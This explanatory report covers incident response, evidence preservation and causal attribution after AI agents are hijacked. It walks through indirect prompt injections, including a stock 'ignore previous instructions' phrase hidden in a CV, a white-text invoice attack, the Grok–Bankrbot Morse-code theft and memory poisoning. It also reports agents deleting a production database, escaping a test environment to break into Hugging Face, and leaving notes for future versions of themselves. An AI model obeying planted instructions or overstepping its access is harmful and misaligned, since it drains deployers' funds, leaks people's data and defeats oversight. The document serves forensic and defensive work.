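# Legal liability and forensic attribution after an AI agent is hijacked

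## What it means for an AI agent to be hijacked, and who is involved

An AI agent is software built on a language model that carries out tasks by using tools such as email, databases and payment systems. An agent is hijacked when an outsider gets it to act for the outsider's purposes with the access that its deployer or user gave it. The deployer is the business or person that puts the agent to work, and the user is whoever gives it tasks. An outsider can sometimes hijack an agent without a password or a break-in, by writing an instruction into an invoice, email or web page that the agent will later read. The agent may then send out records or money from the deployer's accounts.

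After an agent is hijacked, someone has to establish which text made it act and who wrote that text. These technical findings affect the legal questions of who can recover money and which of several companies pays for the remaining losses. Lawyers have long used "agent" for a person who acts on another's behalf. In this report, "legal agent" means that person, and "agent" alone means the software.

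### How an agent works

A language model takes in text and produces text, so it cannot send an email or pay a bill on its own. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, distinguishes the model from the system around it. That system includes tools and a "harness", the program that connects the model to the tools.

Suppose a clerk asks an agent to pay the week's invoices. The harness gives the model the deployer's standing instructions, the clerk's request and a list of available tools. The model then produces a tool call, a short piece of structured text that specifies an action, such as opening an invoice file. The harness runs the call and adds the result, in this case the text of the invoice, to the model's input. The model uses this longer input to produce its next call, perhaps a payment, and the loop continues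 until the task is done.

Most useful tools also need credentials, which are the passwords, keys or access codes that a mail server or bank uses to recognise a customer. The agent uses credentials that the deployer has supplied, so a bank sees a valid order from a known customer, whatever text prompted it. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance that several governments' agencies issued jointly, distinguishes agents from ordinary generative AI by their ability to plan and act without anyone stepping in. Ordinary generative AI makes text or images for a person to use.

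### Why a model can mistake content for an instruction

A language model receives everything, from the deployer's rules to the small print of an invoice, as one continuous run of text. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, contrasts this with SQL injection, an older attack on websites in which an attacker types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers can fully prevent SQL injection because a database can keep what a visitor types separate from the commands it executes. A language model predicts the next word or fragment of a word from all the text so far, and nothing in that process inherently separates data from instructions.

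A prompt injection is text that a model treats as an instruction, although its author had no right to instruct it. It is "indirect" when the author hides it in content that the agent reads. In David C's example, a recruiter's system uses a model to score CVs, and a candidate uses hidden text in a CV to tell the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the CV for interview. The model may comply.

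Developers wrap each stretch of text in tags that record its role, such as system instruction, user request or tool output, and they train models to give tool output no authority. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) investigated why these tags fail. They put identical passages of web text inside each kind of tag and trained a simple classifier to tell, from the model's internal activity, which tag surrounded the passage. Since the wording never varied, the classifier could learn only the effect of the tags. They then ran it on a conversation in which they had tagged every line as the user's. Despite the user tags, passages written in the style of the model's own reasoning scored an average of 85% as reasoning and only 2% as user text.

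The same measure predicted successful attacks. Across 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, Ye and colleagues found that the success rate rose from 2% where the measured confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest. This is a correlation, but a second experiment gives stronger evidence of a cause. The researchers forged passages of reasoning that justified a harmful request. When they reworded the passages to remove the model's characteristic style but keep the argument, the success rate fell from 61% to 10%. The wording of an attack therefore matters a good deal, and a plain fake command often fails. In a test with 100 attacks hidden in a web page, such a command worked at most 2% of the time on every model but one.

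David C likens the model to a "confused deputy", a program with high privileges that someone with low privileges tricks into using them. He argues that it will always be possible to trick such a model, so a deployer should assume the worst that an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. The damage then depends mostly on what the agent can access. The Frontier Model Forum points to a combination that practitioners call the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside world. Removing any one of these restricts what an injection can do, but makes the agent somewhat less useful.

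### An invented example: the distributor

The company and incident in this example are invented, and the figures stay the same throughout. A distributor in California uses an agent for accounts payable. The agent reads incoming invoices and can query customer records, send email, and release wire transfers under $50,000 without anyone's approval. It therefore has all three parts of the trifecta, as well as payment authority. The distributor rents the agent from a platform provider, which built the agent on another company's model.

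The hijack runs as follows:

1. The attacker places hidden text in a PDF invoice, for example white letters on a white background, and the invoice arrives among the documents the agent processes.
2. The agent opens the file as part of its normal work. A person looking at the page would see an ordinary invoice, but the software that extracts the text passes on the hidden words along with the visible ones.
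3. The model treats the hidden words as an instruction and produces a call to the customer database, then another to the email tool.
4. The harness runs both calls with the distributor's credentials, and 12,400 customer records go to an outside address.
5. The model also produces six payment orders of $48,000 each. Every one falls below the approval limit, so no employee sees a request to confirm it.

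The customers whose records leaked are individuals, mostly sole traders, and their records include Social Security numbers. The bank recalls part of the money.

| Item | Figure |
|---|---|
| Distributor's annual revenue | $60 million |
| Records emailed out | 12,400 |
| US sole traders, with Social Security numbers | 10,300, of whom 3,900 are Californian |
| People in the EU | 2,100 |
| Wires sent | 6 × $48,000 = $288,000 |
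| Amount the bank recalls | $90,000 |
| Payments lost | $198,000 |
| Response costs | $340,000 |
| Direct loss (payments lost plus response costs) | $538,000 |
| Platform contract | $120,000 a year, with liability capped at 12 months' fees |
| Cyber insurance policy | $3 million limit, $25,000 retention, $100,000 sublimit for fraudulent transfers |

The retention is the part of a loss that the insured company bears itself, and a sublimit is a lower limit within the policy for one kind of loss. The direct loss excludes anything the distributor may later owe the people whose records leaked, but it is still more than four times the $120,000 that the platform contract allows the distributor to claim.

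### Other routes into an agent

Hidden text in a document is one of several ways to hijack an agent. An attacker can also poison an agent's memory, the notes that some agents keep from one task to the next. The Frontier Model Forum observes that a false premise stored there can keep shaping the agent's actions long after its source is gone. In the distributor's case, an invoice the agent read in March might leave a note that a supplier has new bank details, and the agent might then send payments to the wrong account in June.

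A malicious or compromised tool gives an attacker two ways to interfere with the agent. For example, a plug-in that looks up exchange rates can run harmful code, and its output goes directly into the text the model works from. An attacker who steals the agent's access key can call the bank or the database directly, and the model may never run. The deployer's loss can look the same from outside as one caused by hijacking, but strictly speaking the attacker has impersonated the agent rather than hijacked it.

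An injection can also be the first step in a conventional attack. The Australian Cyber Security Centre describes phishing emails that contain prompts meant to make an email-monitoring agent download malware.

### The Grok and Bankrbot theft

On 4 May 2026, someone used an encoded message on the social network X to move 3 billion units of a cryptocurrency out of a wallet linked to Grok, xAI's chatbot. The theft involved two AI systems from different companies, and accounts of it differ on points that would matter in a lawsuit.

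Bankless' *The Bankr $DRB Surge* (2025) reports that in March 2025 a user asked Grok to name a new crypto token. Grok suggested DebtReliefBot, or DRB, and the user launched it through Bankr, a trading service whose agent, Bankrbot, takes orders from posts on X. A share of DRB trading fees went to a wallet tied to Grok's account. Within days the fees had passed $200,000, according to a post from the Base blockchain network that ForkLog quoted.

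Bankr automatically creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with it. According to BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet*, Bankr's founder, known as 0xDeployer, said that nobody at xAI administered Grok's wallet and that whoever controlled Grok's X account controlled the wallet. Bankr also said it did not hold the keys. But BeInCrypto reports that Bankr signed and broadcast the transfer, so Bankr's description does not settle who had practical control of the money.

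The first step was to widen the wallet's powers. Bankr sells memberships as non-fungible tokens, which are unique digital items, and a wallet that holds one can make larger transfers. BeInCrypto reports that the attacker sent this token to Grok's wallet as a gift, which enabled the full set of transfer functions. *How Grok got prompt-injected* (Rivera Campos, 2026), an article for the security company Giskard, gives the same sequence. According to CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* (2026), however, the attacker found the token already in the wallet. The gift version has more support, though a third source for it, the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556* (2026), adds little because it draws partly on the Giskard article. Base, a public ledger, records the token's movements, and that record should show which version is correct.

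The attacker then posted a string of Morse code to Grok and asked for a translation. Grok posted the translation as a reply, which told Bankrbot in plain English to send 3 billion DRB to a given wallet. Bankrbot treated the reply as a command from the account that controlled the money and sent the tokens. The original post has since disappeared, and CryptoSlate, which could not examine it, notes that it may have used other tricks besides Morse code. The recipient moved the tokens to a second wallet and sold them, and the attacker's X profile disappeared within minutes.

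Grok had translated a puzzle, which is an ordinary task. The harm arose because a second system treated Grok's public output as a payment order. 0xDeployer said that an earlier version of Bankrbot ignored all replies from Grok, to stop one model from injecting instructions into another, but that this block was lost when Bankr rewrote the agent. Bankr has since added a stricter block.

Reported values for the tokens range from about $150,000 to $200,000. BeInCrypto puts them near $174,000 at the time of the transfer, CryptoSlate gives a range of $155,000 to $200,000, and the AI Incident Database gives $200,000. *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet*, an entry in the OECD's AI incident monitor, contains two different ranges. The sale itself unsettled the price of DRB, which probably explains some of the spread. A claimant would have to choose a time at which to value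 the tokens and justify that choice.

The attacker returned about 80% of the money, and the parties dispute why. 0xDeployer announced the return and said Bankr would discuss the remaining 20% with holders of DRB. CryptoSlate mentions reports that the attacker kept some of the tokens as an informal "bug bounty", a reward companies pay people who report security flaws. The DRB Task Force, a group from the token's community, rejected that description and called the episode outright theft. It said the attacker offered to return 80% only after the community had obtained his personal details.

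### When no outsider is involved

Agents also cause losses without any attacker. In April 2026, Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, took nine seconds to delete the production database and backups of PocketOS, a company that makes software for rental businesses. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) attributes the deletion to the agent misreading a routine task and reports a 30-hour outage. According to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*, PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, put more of the blame on the surrounding systems. His hosting company, Railway, kept the backups on the same storage volume as the live data and let a single API call erase both without confirmation. The agent's access code also had broad permissions.

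Nobody had planted an instruction at PocketOS, so there was no criminal to pursue and no intruder for an insurer to recognise. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026) notes that cyber policies tend to assume unauthorised entry and may not pay out when a company's own agent deletes its records using valid credentials. An agent can also become the intruder. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and, DW reported, broke into the AI repository Hugging Face without an outside attacker.

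In the first hours after a loss, a hijack can look much like a mistake by the agent. The distributor would see records and wire transfers being sent under its own agent's credentials, but it could not tell whether the agent had been hijacked until someone found the hidden text in the invoice.

### The parties

| Party | Role | In the distributor's case |
|---|---|---|
| User | Gives the agent its tasks | Accounts staff |
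| Deployer | Puts the agent to work and grants its access | The distributor |
| Platform provider | Builds and supplies the agent | The company that charges $120,000 a year |
| Model developer | Makes the underlying language model | The platform provider's own supplier |
| Host of the planted content | Owns or runs the page, account or service that carried the instruction | Whoever's account or server delivered the invoice |
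| Attacker | Plants the instruction or tampers with the agent | Unknown at first |
| Bank | Carries out the payments and tries to recall them | The distributor's bank, and the banks that received the wires |
| Insurer | Covers part of the loss under a policy | The cyber insurer |
| People harmed | Lose money, or control of their personal data | The 12,400 people in the records, besides the distributor itself |

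The host may be innocent, since an attacker can use a hacked mailbox or a comment box on somebody else's website. One party can also fill several roles, and a role can be hard to assign. The AI Incident Database lists both Bankr and xAI as alleged developers of the systems in the Grok theft. Its alleged deployers include Bankr and the X user accused of the theft, although that user deployed nothing in the sense used here. xAI never set out to run a wallet, while Bankr says the wallet belonged to whoever controlled Grok's account. A court would have to examine what each company built and could have switched off, rather than rely on these labels.

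### Four legal terms

Claims among these parties draw on a few legal concepts. A party is liable for *negligence* if it owed someone a duty of care and harmed them by failing to take reasonable care. *Vicarious liability* makes one party liable for another's wrong because of their relationship, as an employer is for an employee's, even if the first party was not at fault. *Product liability* makes the manufacturer, and sometimes the seller, of a defective product liable for the harm it causes, often without proof of carelessness. A claimant must also prove *causation*, usually by showing that the harm would not have occurred without the conduct and that the two are connected closely enough for the law to hold the defendant responsible.

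## Stopping the agent and preserving the records

When the distributor notices the missing money, its agent may still be running and able to make payments. Some of the evidence is in systems that overwrite or delete their records, sometimes within a day. The distributor therefore has to cut off the agent's access and copy its state before anyone starts repairs.

### Stopping the agent

The distributor should first revoke the agent's credentials at the services that accept them, starting with the bank. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre advises organisations to disable an abused agent's tools or make them read-only, to revoke the tokens its connectors use, and to keep these measures reversible. A token is a code that a service issues to a program in place of a password. Refresh tokens, which let a program obtain new tokens, can survive an incomplete revocation, according to Reco's *AI Agent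 Incident Response Runbook*. Someone should therefore check that the agent can no longer access the services. Meanwhile, a colleague should phone the bank about recalling the wires.

The next step is to pause the agent's program, which preserves its working memory. Closing the program would discard that memory. AI Investigations (2026), an anonymous playbook, recommends this order. If the platform provider hosts the agent, only the provider can pause it this way.

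Restarting a hijacked agent can erase evidence. In *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, Gruber and Hilgert (2026) studied OpenClaw, a popular open-source assistant, by comparing copies of its disk taken before and after each action. Each time OpenClaw starts, it deletes runtime logs older than 24 hours. A technician who restarts such an agent on Monday to see whether it still works could erase Friday's log.

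The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) recommends making forensic copies before containment. Some of its containment measures, such as resetting an agent's memory and purging its conversation history, would destroy evidence if done first. But it makes little sense to wait for copies while money is leaving. The distributor can revoke credentials at the bank immediately and make the copies afterwards, because revoking them doesn't alter the agent's memory.

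Investigators copy the shortest-lived evidence first. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) ranks AI evidence by how quickly it disappears. The memory of the chips running the model is lost first, often between one request and the next. Next is the assembled context, the full text the model received for a single call, which is usually lost unless someone logged it. Server logs, document stores and agent memory last longer, and the model's weights and training data last longest. A deployer can rarely access the chip memory, the weights or the training data. The distributor would copy any open session first, then export the platform's logs and the agent's memory.

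### Why cleaning up can destroy the proof

Quarantining the malicious email keeps it away from staff and the agent, whereas deleting it could destroy the hidden text that proves the hijack. A printout or screenshot would not show that text, and re-saving the attached file might drop it. The distributor needs the original, unaltered file and the email that carried it, because the email's headers record the servers it passed through.

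An agent's memory can be just as important. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a failure that spreads over several sessions:

1. The agent reads a web page containing a planted instruction.
2. The page is so long that the harness summarises the conversation to save space, and the summary drops a restriction the user had set.
3. Content from the page enters the agent's memory.
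4. A later session retrieves that entry, and the agent takes a prohibited action.
5. The harness restores the workspace to an earlier state.

An investigator who examined only the later session would not see the web page. The memory entry connects the two sessions, so wiping it could hide the cause of the harmful action.

### The records to keep

How long each record lasts depends on contracts and settings, so the periods below are only a guide.

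| Record | What it can show | Who usually holds it | How long it usually lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's request | The task the clerk set, and whether the agent went beyond it | Platform provider, deployer | Until someone deletes the session or the contract period ends |
| System instructions | The rules in force that day | Platform provider, deployer | Until the next edit, unless the system saves old versions |
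| Retrieved content in its original bytes | The planted text | Deployer for emails and files, outside host for web pages | Until deletion; web pages can change at any time |
| Tool calls and results | What the agent did and what each tool returned | Platform provider, and each service the agent called | Days to months |
| Agent memory | Instructions or false facts from earlier sessions | Platform provider or deployer | Until the agent or a user overwrites it |
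| Model version and settings | Which model acted, and how it was configured | Model developer, with a version label in the platform's log | Until the developer updates or retires the model |
| Reasoning text | How the model appeared to interpret the planted text | Model developer; others often get only a summary | Varies by contract |
| Permissions and approvals | What the agent could do, and whether a person confirmed it | Deployer, platform provider | Until the next change, unless a log records changes |
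| Identity and network logs | Whose credentials the agent used, and where data went | Deployer, its cloud provider | A week to a year in Microsoft's business services, depending on log and licence |
| Bank messages | Payment orders, recipients and recall requests | Banks | Five years for US wires of $3,000 or more |

The tool log alone can show that an agent paid a certain account, but not what the user had requested. Some agents also cite the input they relied on by a local label such as "in-3", which can't be interpreted without the list that links labels to documents. *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings* (Yun, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 64 saved runs of a simulated banking agent. Without the list, a Sonnet model still named a source in 26 of the 28 cases where the answer depended on the list. It was right in 22 of them, but only by guessing. The distributor should therefore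 export the list along with the log.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun point out that a provider may update or retire a model without notice before anyone examines it, and that investigators usually cannot verify that the model they test is the one that caused the harm. The distributor should ask the vendor to confirm in writing exactly which version the agent was using and, if possible, to keep that version available.

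### Gaps that a deployer may find

Some contracts provide for zero retention, meaning the model developer does not store prompts and outputs after answering. This protects privacy, but the deployer then has to rely on its own logs and the platform provider's. In 2025, OpenAI's standard practice was to keep business customers' API prompts and outputs for up to 30 days. That May, in a copyright case brought by *The New York Times*, a US court ordered OpenAI to preserve output it would otherwise have deleted. OpenAI said the order did not affect customers with zero-retention agreements. The distributor has to check both its own contract with the platform provider and the provider's contract with the model developer.

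Providers may also withhold the model's reasoning. Gruber and Hilgert found that the providers of flagship models such as Claude and Gemini returned summaries of it, sometimes with an encrypted version that the customer cannot read. They still found the summaries from one Gemini model informative. But the provider chooses how much of the reasoning to release, and it may hold better evidence than its customer.

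A log can also be incomplete without anyone knowing. In July 2025, Zack Korman of the security-training company Pistachio noticed that Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that reads company files, sometimes summarised a file without recording the access in the customer's audit log. A user could cause this just by asking Copilot not to link to the file, according to Korman's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*. Microsoft scheduled a full fix for 17 August and told Korman it did not plan to notify customers. Another researcher, Michael Bargury, had disclosed the flaw a year earlier. Audit logs from before the fix therefore cannot prove that nobody used Copilot to read a given file.

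Datadog Security Labs' *Copilot Studio logging gaps* reports that some administrative actions in Microsoft's tool for building agents produced no log entry, even though Microsoft listed them as logged. An investigator can check for such gaps by repeating a harmless action and seeing whether it appears in the log. The Australian Cyber Security Centre warns that an agent's monitoring may not cover the tools it uses, so the distributor should also collect logs from the mail server and database themselves.

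### Hashes and custody records

The distributor will later have to show that nobody altered its copies. Hashes and a custody record help it do so. A hash is a short string of characters that a program computes from a file, and changing even one character of the file produces a different hash. If a file's hash a year later matches the one taken on the first day, the file is almost certainly unchanged. The custody record lists who copied each item, when and from where, and everyone who has handled it since.

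Some systems use hash chains, in which each log entry includes the hash of the previous one, so deleting an entry leaves a visible break. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a measured overhead of only about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes of storage per event, or about half a megabyte for a thousand events.

However, a hash cannot show that a log was accurate when someone copied it. The Australian Cyber Security Centre says a compromised agent can alter logs. *HANSARD* (2026), a proposed design for recording what groups of agents do, therefore requires the recording to happen outside the agents' reach.

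The copies need protection too. The Cloud Security Alliance recommends treating interaction logs as archives of sensitive data because prompts routinely contain personal information. The distributor's execution log may include the same Social Security numbers that the attacker took, so they could leak again from its evidence folder.

### The legal hold and penalties for lost data

In the United States, a party must preserve relevant evidence once it reasonably expects a lawsuit. With $198,000 lost and thousands of people's records leaked, the distributor should assume that this duty applies from the first day. It meets the duty by issuing a legal hold, in which it tells staff to keep relevant material, including anything they write to each other about the incident, and tells the IT department to switch off automatic deletion.

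Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 37(e) sets the penalties US federal courts can impose for losing electronic evidence. It applies when information is lost because a party failed to take reasonable steps to preserve it, and the information cannot be restored or replaced. If the loss harms the other side's case, the judge may order measures no greater than necessary to cure that harm, such as letting the jury hear about the loss. The judge must find that the party intended to deprive its opponent of the evidence before telling the jury to presume that the missing information was unfavourable to that party, dismissing the case or entering a default judgment.

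If a technician wipes the agent's memory in good faith, the distributor should not face the harshest penalties. It would still have lost its proof, and the court might let the vendor tell the jury why the proof is missing. The rule does not cover information lost before the duty to preserve began, so a zero-retention contract signed years earlier does not in itself violate it.

### Preservation letters

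Much of the evidence belongs to companies that do not yet expect to be sued. A preservation letter puts them on notice. The distributor's letter should identify the agent, the sessions and the time window, list the records to preserve, and ask the platform provider to suspend deletion and confirm that it has done so. The distributor should also send a copy to the model developer, even without a contract between them, because the platform provider may not hold the reasoning text or exact model version.

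In a letter dated 3 August, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 other state attorneys general asked OpenAI to preserve records of its models' intrusion into Hugging Face. The letter lists 11 categories of material that go well beyond the intrusion, including internal investigations, earlier unauthorised access by OpenAI's models, staff complaints about testing safeguards, and any notes that an agent left "apparently for future versions of itself". The attorneys general warned that failing to preserve the material could lead to sanctions for spoliation (destroying or losing evidence).

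The investigators were examining how a company tests its models, so they had reason to ask for years of policies and complaints. A deployer that wants the records of one hijacking does better with a letter limited to those records, because the vendor can act on it the same day and will find it harder to dismiss as unreasonable.

The letter was a request, but the Alabama Attorney General (2026) announced a subpoena on 24 August. *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (Alabama Attorney General, 2026) requires OpenAI to identify who destroyed any missing document, when, how and why. OpenAI must also list each document it withholds as legally privileged and keep the original. A careful custody record makes such questions far easier for a company to answer.

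### Whether an investigator's report stays confidential

The distributor will probably hire outside investigators, and anyone who later sues it will want the investigators' report. US law protects from disclosure confidential communications with a lawyer for legal advice, and documents that a party prepares because it expects litigation. Neither protection covers the underlying facts, so the logs are not protected.

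After its 2019 data breach, Capital One had its law firm sign an agreement for the security company Mandiant to investigate. In 2020 a federal court in Virginia nevertheless ordered the bank to hand over Mandiant's report. Capital One already had a contract with Mandiant for similar work, had first paid for the investigation from a business budget, and had shared the report with about 50 employees, four regulators and its accountants. The court concluded that Mandiant would have written much the same report even without the prospect of a lawsuit.

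Federal courts ordered the law firm Clark Hill and the convenience-store chain Rutter's to produce similar reports in 2021. In 2015, a court had let Target withhold most of the disputed material from an investigation done for its lawyers, because Target had run a separate, ordinary investigation as well. Clark Hill said it had also run two investigations, but the judge found little support for this in the record.

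A separate contract through a lawyer therefore helps keep a report confidential only if the work is also different and few people receive the results. The distributor can have one team restore its systems and write up the facts, while another advises its lawyers. After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI promised to give the attorneys general a technical report and publish its findings, according to The Next Web's *15 states want every record of the OpenAI agent*. It can hardly expect to keep that material confidential.

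### Logging duties under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act will require some companies to keep logs whether or not they expect a lawsuit. Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. In the Act's 2024 text, Articles 19 and 26(6) require providers and deployers to keep the logs they control for at least six months.

These duties do not apply yet. An amending regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the obligations for high-risk systems, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The National Law Review reports that the date for stand-alone systems moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. These include AI used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. The rules for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, apply from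 2028.

An agent that pays invoices is not on that list, so the distributor's agent would probably fall outside these duties even after 2027. Deployers of such agents have to require logging in their contracts. Even for a high-risk system, six months may pass before a lawsuit begins, and only a legal hold would then stop the logs from being deleted on schedule.

### The distributor's first day

1. Note the time of discovery, revoke the agent's access to the bank, email and customer database, and test that it fails. Have a colleague phone the bank.
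2. Pause the agent, or have the platform provider do so.
3. Export the open session, execution log and memory, then the system instructions, permissions and approval settings.
4. Quarantine the invoice email and save the original message and PDF.
5. Export the mail, database, sign-in and network logs, starting from before the invoice arrived.
6. Hash every file, store the copies where the agent has no access, and start the custody record.
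7. Issue the legal hold and switch off automatic deletion.
8. Send preservation letters to the platform provider, the model developer and the banks.
9. Have a lawyer engage the investigators who will advise on legal claims.

One common mistake is to ask the agent why it made the payments. The model would compose a new explanation from whatever text it now has, and that explanation is not a record of what happened. Asking would also add text to the session and might cause the harness to replace the relevant part with a summary. AI Investigations advises against asking until the records are safe.

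Another mistake is to wait until the cause is clear before writing to the vendor. The distributor may need the vendor's logs to find the cause, and if the vendor keeps them for only 30 days, a five-week internal investigation would finish too late to obtain them.

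## Working out what made the agent act

Causal attribution means finding which input made the agent take an action, which is a separate task from finding who wrote that input. The distributor's log shows that its agent opened an invoice, emailed out 12,400 records and ordered six wire transfers. That sequence does not prove that the invoice caused the later actions. The investigator has to rule out other explanations, trace the harmful actions back to a likely source, and then test whether that source caused them.

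### Six possible explanations

| Explanation | What the records tend to show | A check that helps |
|---|---|---|
| Planted instruction | The agent reads outside content, then does things nobody requested | Remove the content and run the agent again |
| User's own request | The request, or an earlier one in the session, asks for the action | Read the whole session and confirm who typed it |
| Model error | The agent departs from the request, but no outside content called for that | Run the same task on clean inputs |
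| Misconfiguration | A wrong standing instruction, a missing approval step or excessive permissions | Compare that day's settings with the intended ones |
| Stolen credentials | The bank or database has orders that match no tool call in the agent's log | Compare the two sets of logs and the network addresses behind the orders |
| Insider | An employee's account changes the agent's instructions, memory or limits | Check change logs and sign-in records |

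The quickest check is for stolen credentials. If a bank received six orders and the execution log contains six matching tool calls, the agent almost certainly sent them. If the log contains none, someone may have used the agent's key directly, or the log may be incomplete.

Several explanations for an agent's action can be true at once. In the Grok theft, a planted instruction worked because Bankr had lost an earlier block when it rewrote its agent. The distributor's $50,000 approval limit explains why nobody stopped the wire transfers, but not why the agent ordered them. An insider could also have written the hidden text, and the agent's log would look the same as if an outsider had.

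Model error is common enough to take seriously. *AgentTracer* (Yao, Wu et al., 2026) found that 25 of 394 steps departed from the user's request in 100 logs that contained no attack. Such errors are also hard to trace. *SIRCA* (Jiang, Lin et al., 2026) describes a tool that starts from a user's complaint or a failed result and looks for the step where the mistake began. Averaged over five models, the tool picked the exact step in 44% of 126 shorter logs and 27% of 58 longer ones, and more capable models were not clearly better. An investigator who cannot find a mistake therefore should not conclude that someone hijacked the agent.

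### Following data from a tool result to a tool call

The most direct method is to look for outside content that reappears in a harmful action. Researchers call the tool result that brings in the content a *source* and the sensitive tool call a *sink*. In the distributor's case, the source is the result of the call that opened the invoice, and the sinks are the calls that sent the email and the payment orders. If the payee's account number appears in the hidden text and in the payment orders, but nowhere in the log before the agent opened the invoice, the invoice probably supplied it.

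Language models often reword what they read, so a search for identical text can miss the connection. Cai, Wen and Tang (2026), in *Ghost in the Agent*, describe a tool called NeuroTaint that works through a saved log in three stages:

1. It maps how content moved from each source through later tool calls, including content that the agent stored in memory and retrieved in another session.
2. At each sink, it looks for that content in the tool call. It checks first for exact matches, then for partial matches, and then for passages with a similar meaning.
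3. If it finds none, it asks a language model whether the agent would have made the same call had the source contained something neutral.

The third stage covers instructions that change which tool the agent chooses without leaving any of their own words in the call. At this stage, NeuroTaint relies on another model's prediction of what the agent would have done instead of running the agent again.

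Cai and colleagues compared NeuroTaint with FIDES, a system that treats any path from an untrusted source to a sensitive tool as strong evidence of influence. On 200 scenarios in which the source had not influenced the action, FIDES raised 106 false alarms and NeuroTaint raised 16. Most of NeuroTaint's false alarms occurred when the source and the action shared a topic, or when the model could have produced the information without the source. A previously unseen account number that appears in both an invoice and a payment is therefore much stronger evidence of influence than a shared supplier's name, which proves little.

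NeuroTaint's exact matching partly relies on a unique code that it adds to each tool result as the agent runs, so a deployer gets the full benefit only by installing it before the incident. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) describes related systems that label untrusted data during a run and can keep it from influencing sensitive tool calls. A deployer that already used such a system would have some of this tracing done.

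### Comparing each action with the user's request

A hijacked agent often mixes the attacker's task with the user's, and the attacker's steps may share no data with each other. AgentTracer, the October 2026 tool that Yao and colleagues built, looks for steps that the user's request did not authorise:

1. It starts from a known harmful action and takes the part of the log back to the most recent user request.
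2. It uses the agent's written reasoning to work out which tool result led to which later call.
3. It expands the request into a list of permitted actions, targets and conditions. A request to pay the bill in a file, for example, lets the file supply the payee and amount but not any new tasks.
4. It flags calls that fall outside the list.
5. It follows the flagged calls backwards. If the chain begins with outside content, AgentTracer reports an injection and the log line where the content entered. Otherwise, it does not blame an injection, because the agent may have misunderstood the request or made an error.

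In the distributor's case, emailing customer records is clearly outside a request to pay the week's invoices. The wire transfers are less obvious, because the clerk did ask the agent to make payments. The investigator would have to show that the payees or amounts do not match the visible invoices.

AgentTracer assumes that the logs are complete and unaltered, and that they include the user's requests, the agent's reasoning, and all tool calls and results. It also assumes that the attack used ordinary language, affected the agent's reasoning, and led to a tool call. A malicious plug-in that sends out data through its own code would leave no separate tool call for AgentTracer to trace.

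AgentTracer relies on records of the agent's reasoning, which is a serious limitation because some model developers release only summaries. It found the entry point in 91% of attacks, but in 74% when Yao and colleagues replaced the links drawn from reasoning with time order.

### Tracing the answer to an auditor's question

An auditor examining a single payment may ask which rule allowed it, where the account number came from, or what led the agent to do something unsafe. Each answer may be in a different part of the log. *Auditing Agent Actions Through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues, September 2026) therefore introduces A3Bench, a set of 1,396 such questions about saved runs of agents on simulated tasks. GPT-4.1 was the agent in most runs, and Qwen3.5-9B in the rest.

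The paper's own system compares the action the agent took with an alternative that lacks the detail in question, such as a payment without that account number. It then measures how much each part of the log affects a small open model's preference between the two, and how closely that part relates to the question. Three small models each rank the possible sources. If their first choices differ, a fourth model picks from their leading candidates.

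| Question | Liu and colleagues' system | Claude Sonnet 4.6 reading the log |
|---|---|---|
| What led to an unsafe action? | 94.8% | 98.8% |
| Which policy governed the action? | 85.9% | 54.3% |
| Which earlier failure affected it? | 41.6% | 22.2% |
| Where did a value, such as an ID, come from? | 36.5% | 67.7% |

The percentages show how often each method found the correct source. In 73% of its errors on the last type of question, the small-model system chose a later mention of the value instead of the first. For the distributor, it might point to a payment order that repeats the account number and miss the invoice that supplied it. A plain text search for the number would be a better first step.

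People also disagree about sources. For 17.6% of the questions, at least one reviewer flagged another source as plausible, and the reviewers settled those cases by discussion. Liu and colleagues caution that their traces describe evidence in the visible history, and do not establish what happened inside the model or assign responsibility to anyone.

### Measuring the model's attention

When a language model produces a word, it gives numerical weights, called attention weights, to the earlier words it draws on. *AttnTrace* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) uses these weights to find the passages that most influenced an output.

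AttnTrace scores each passage by averaging the attention weights of only its five most heavily weighted word fragments, because most words in a passage carry little useful signal. Several copies of an instruction share the model's attention, which makes each copy look less important. AttnTrace therefore repeats the measurement 30 times, each time on a random 40% of the passages, so that fewer copies appear together. It then ranks the passages and, by default, reports the top five.

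In one test of AttnTrace, GPT-4o-mini reviewed an 18,350-word scientific paper containing a hidden instruction to write a favourable review, and recommended acceptance. AttnTrace took 36 seconds to rank the paper's passages and put the one with the hidden instruction first. An invoice with an instruction hidden in white text poses much the same problem, except that the harmful output is a tool call.

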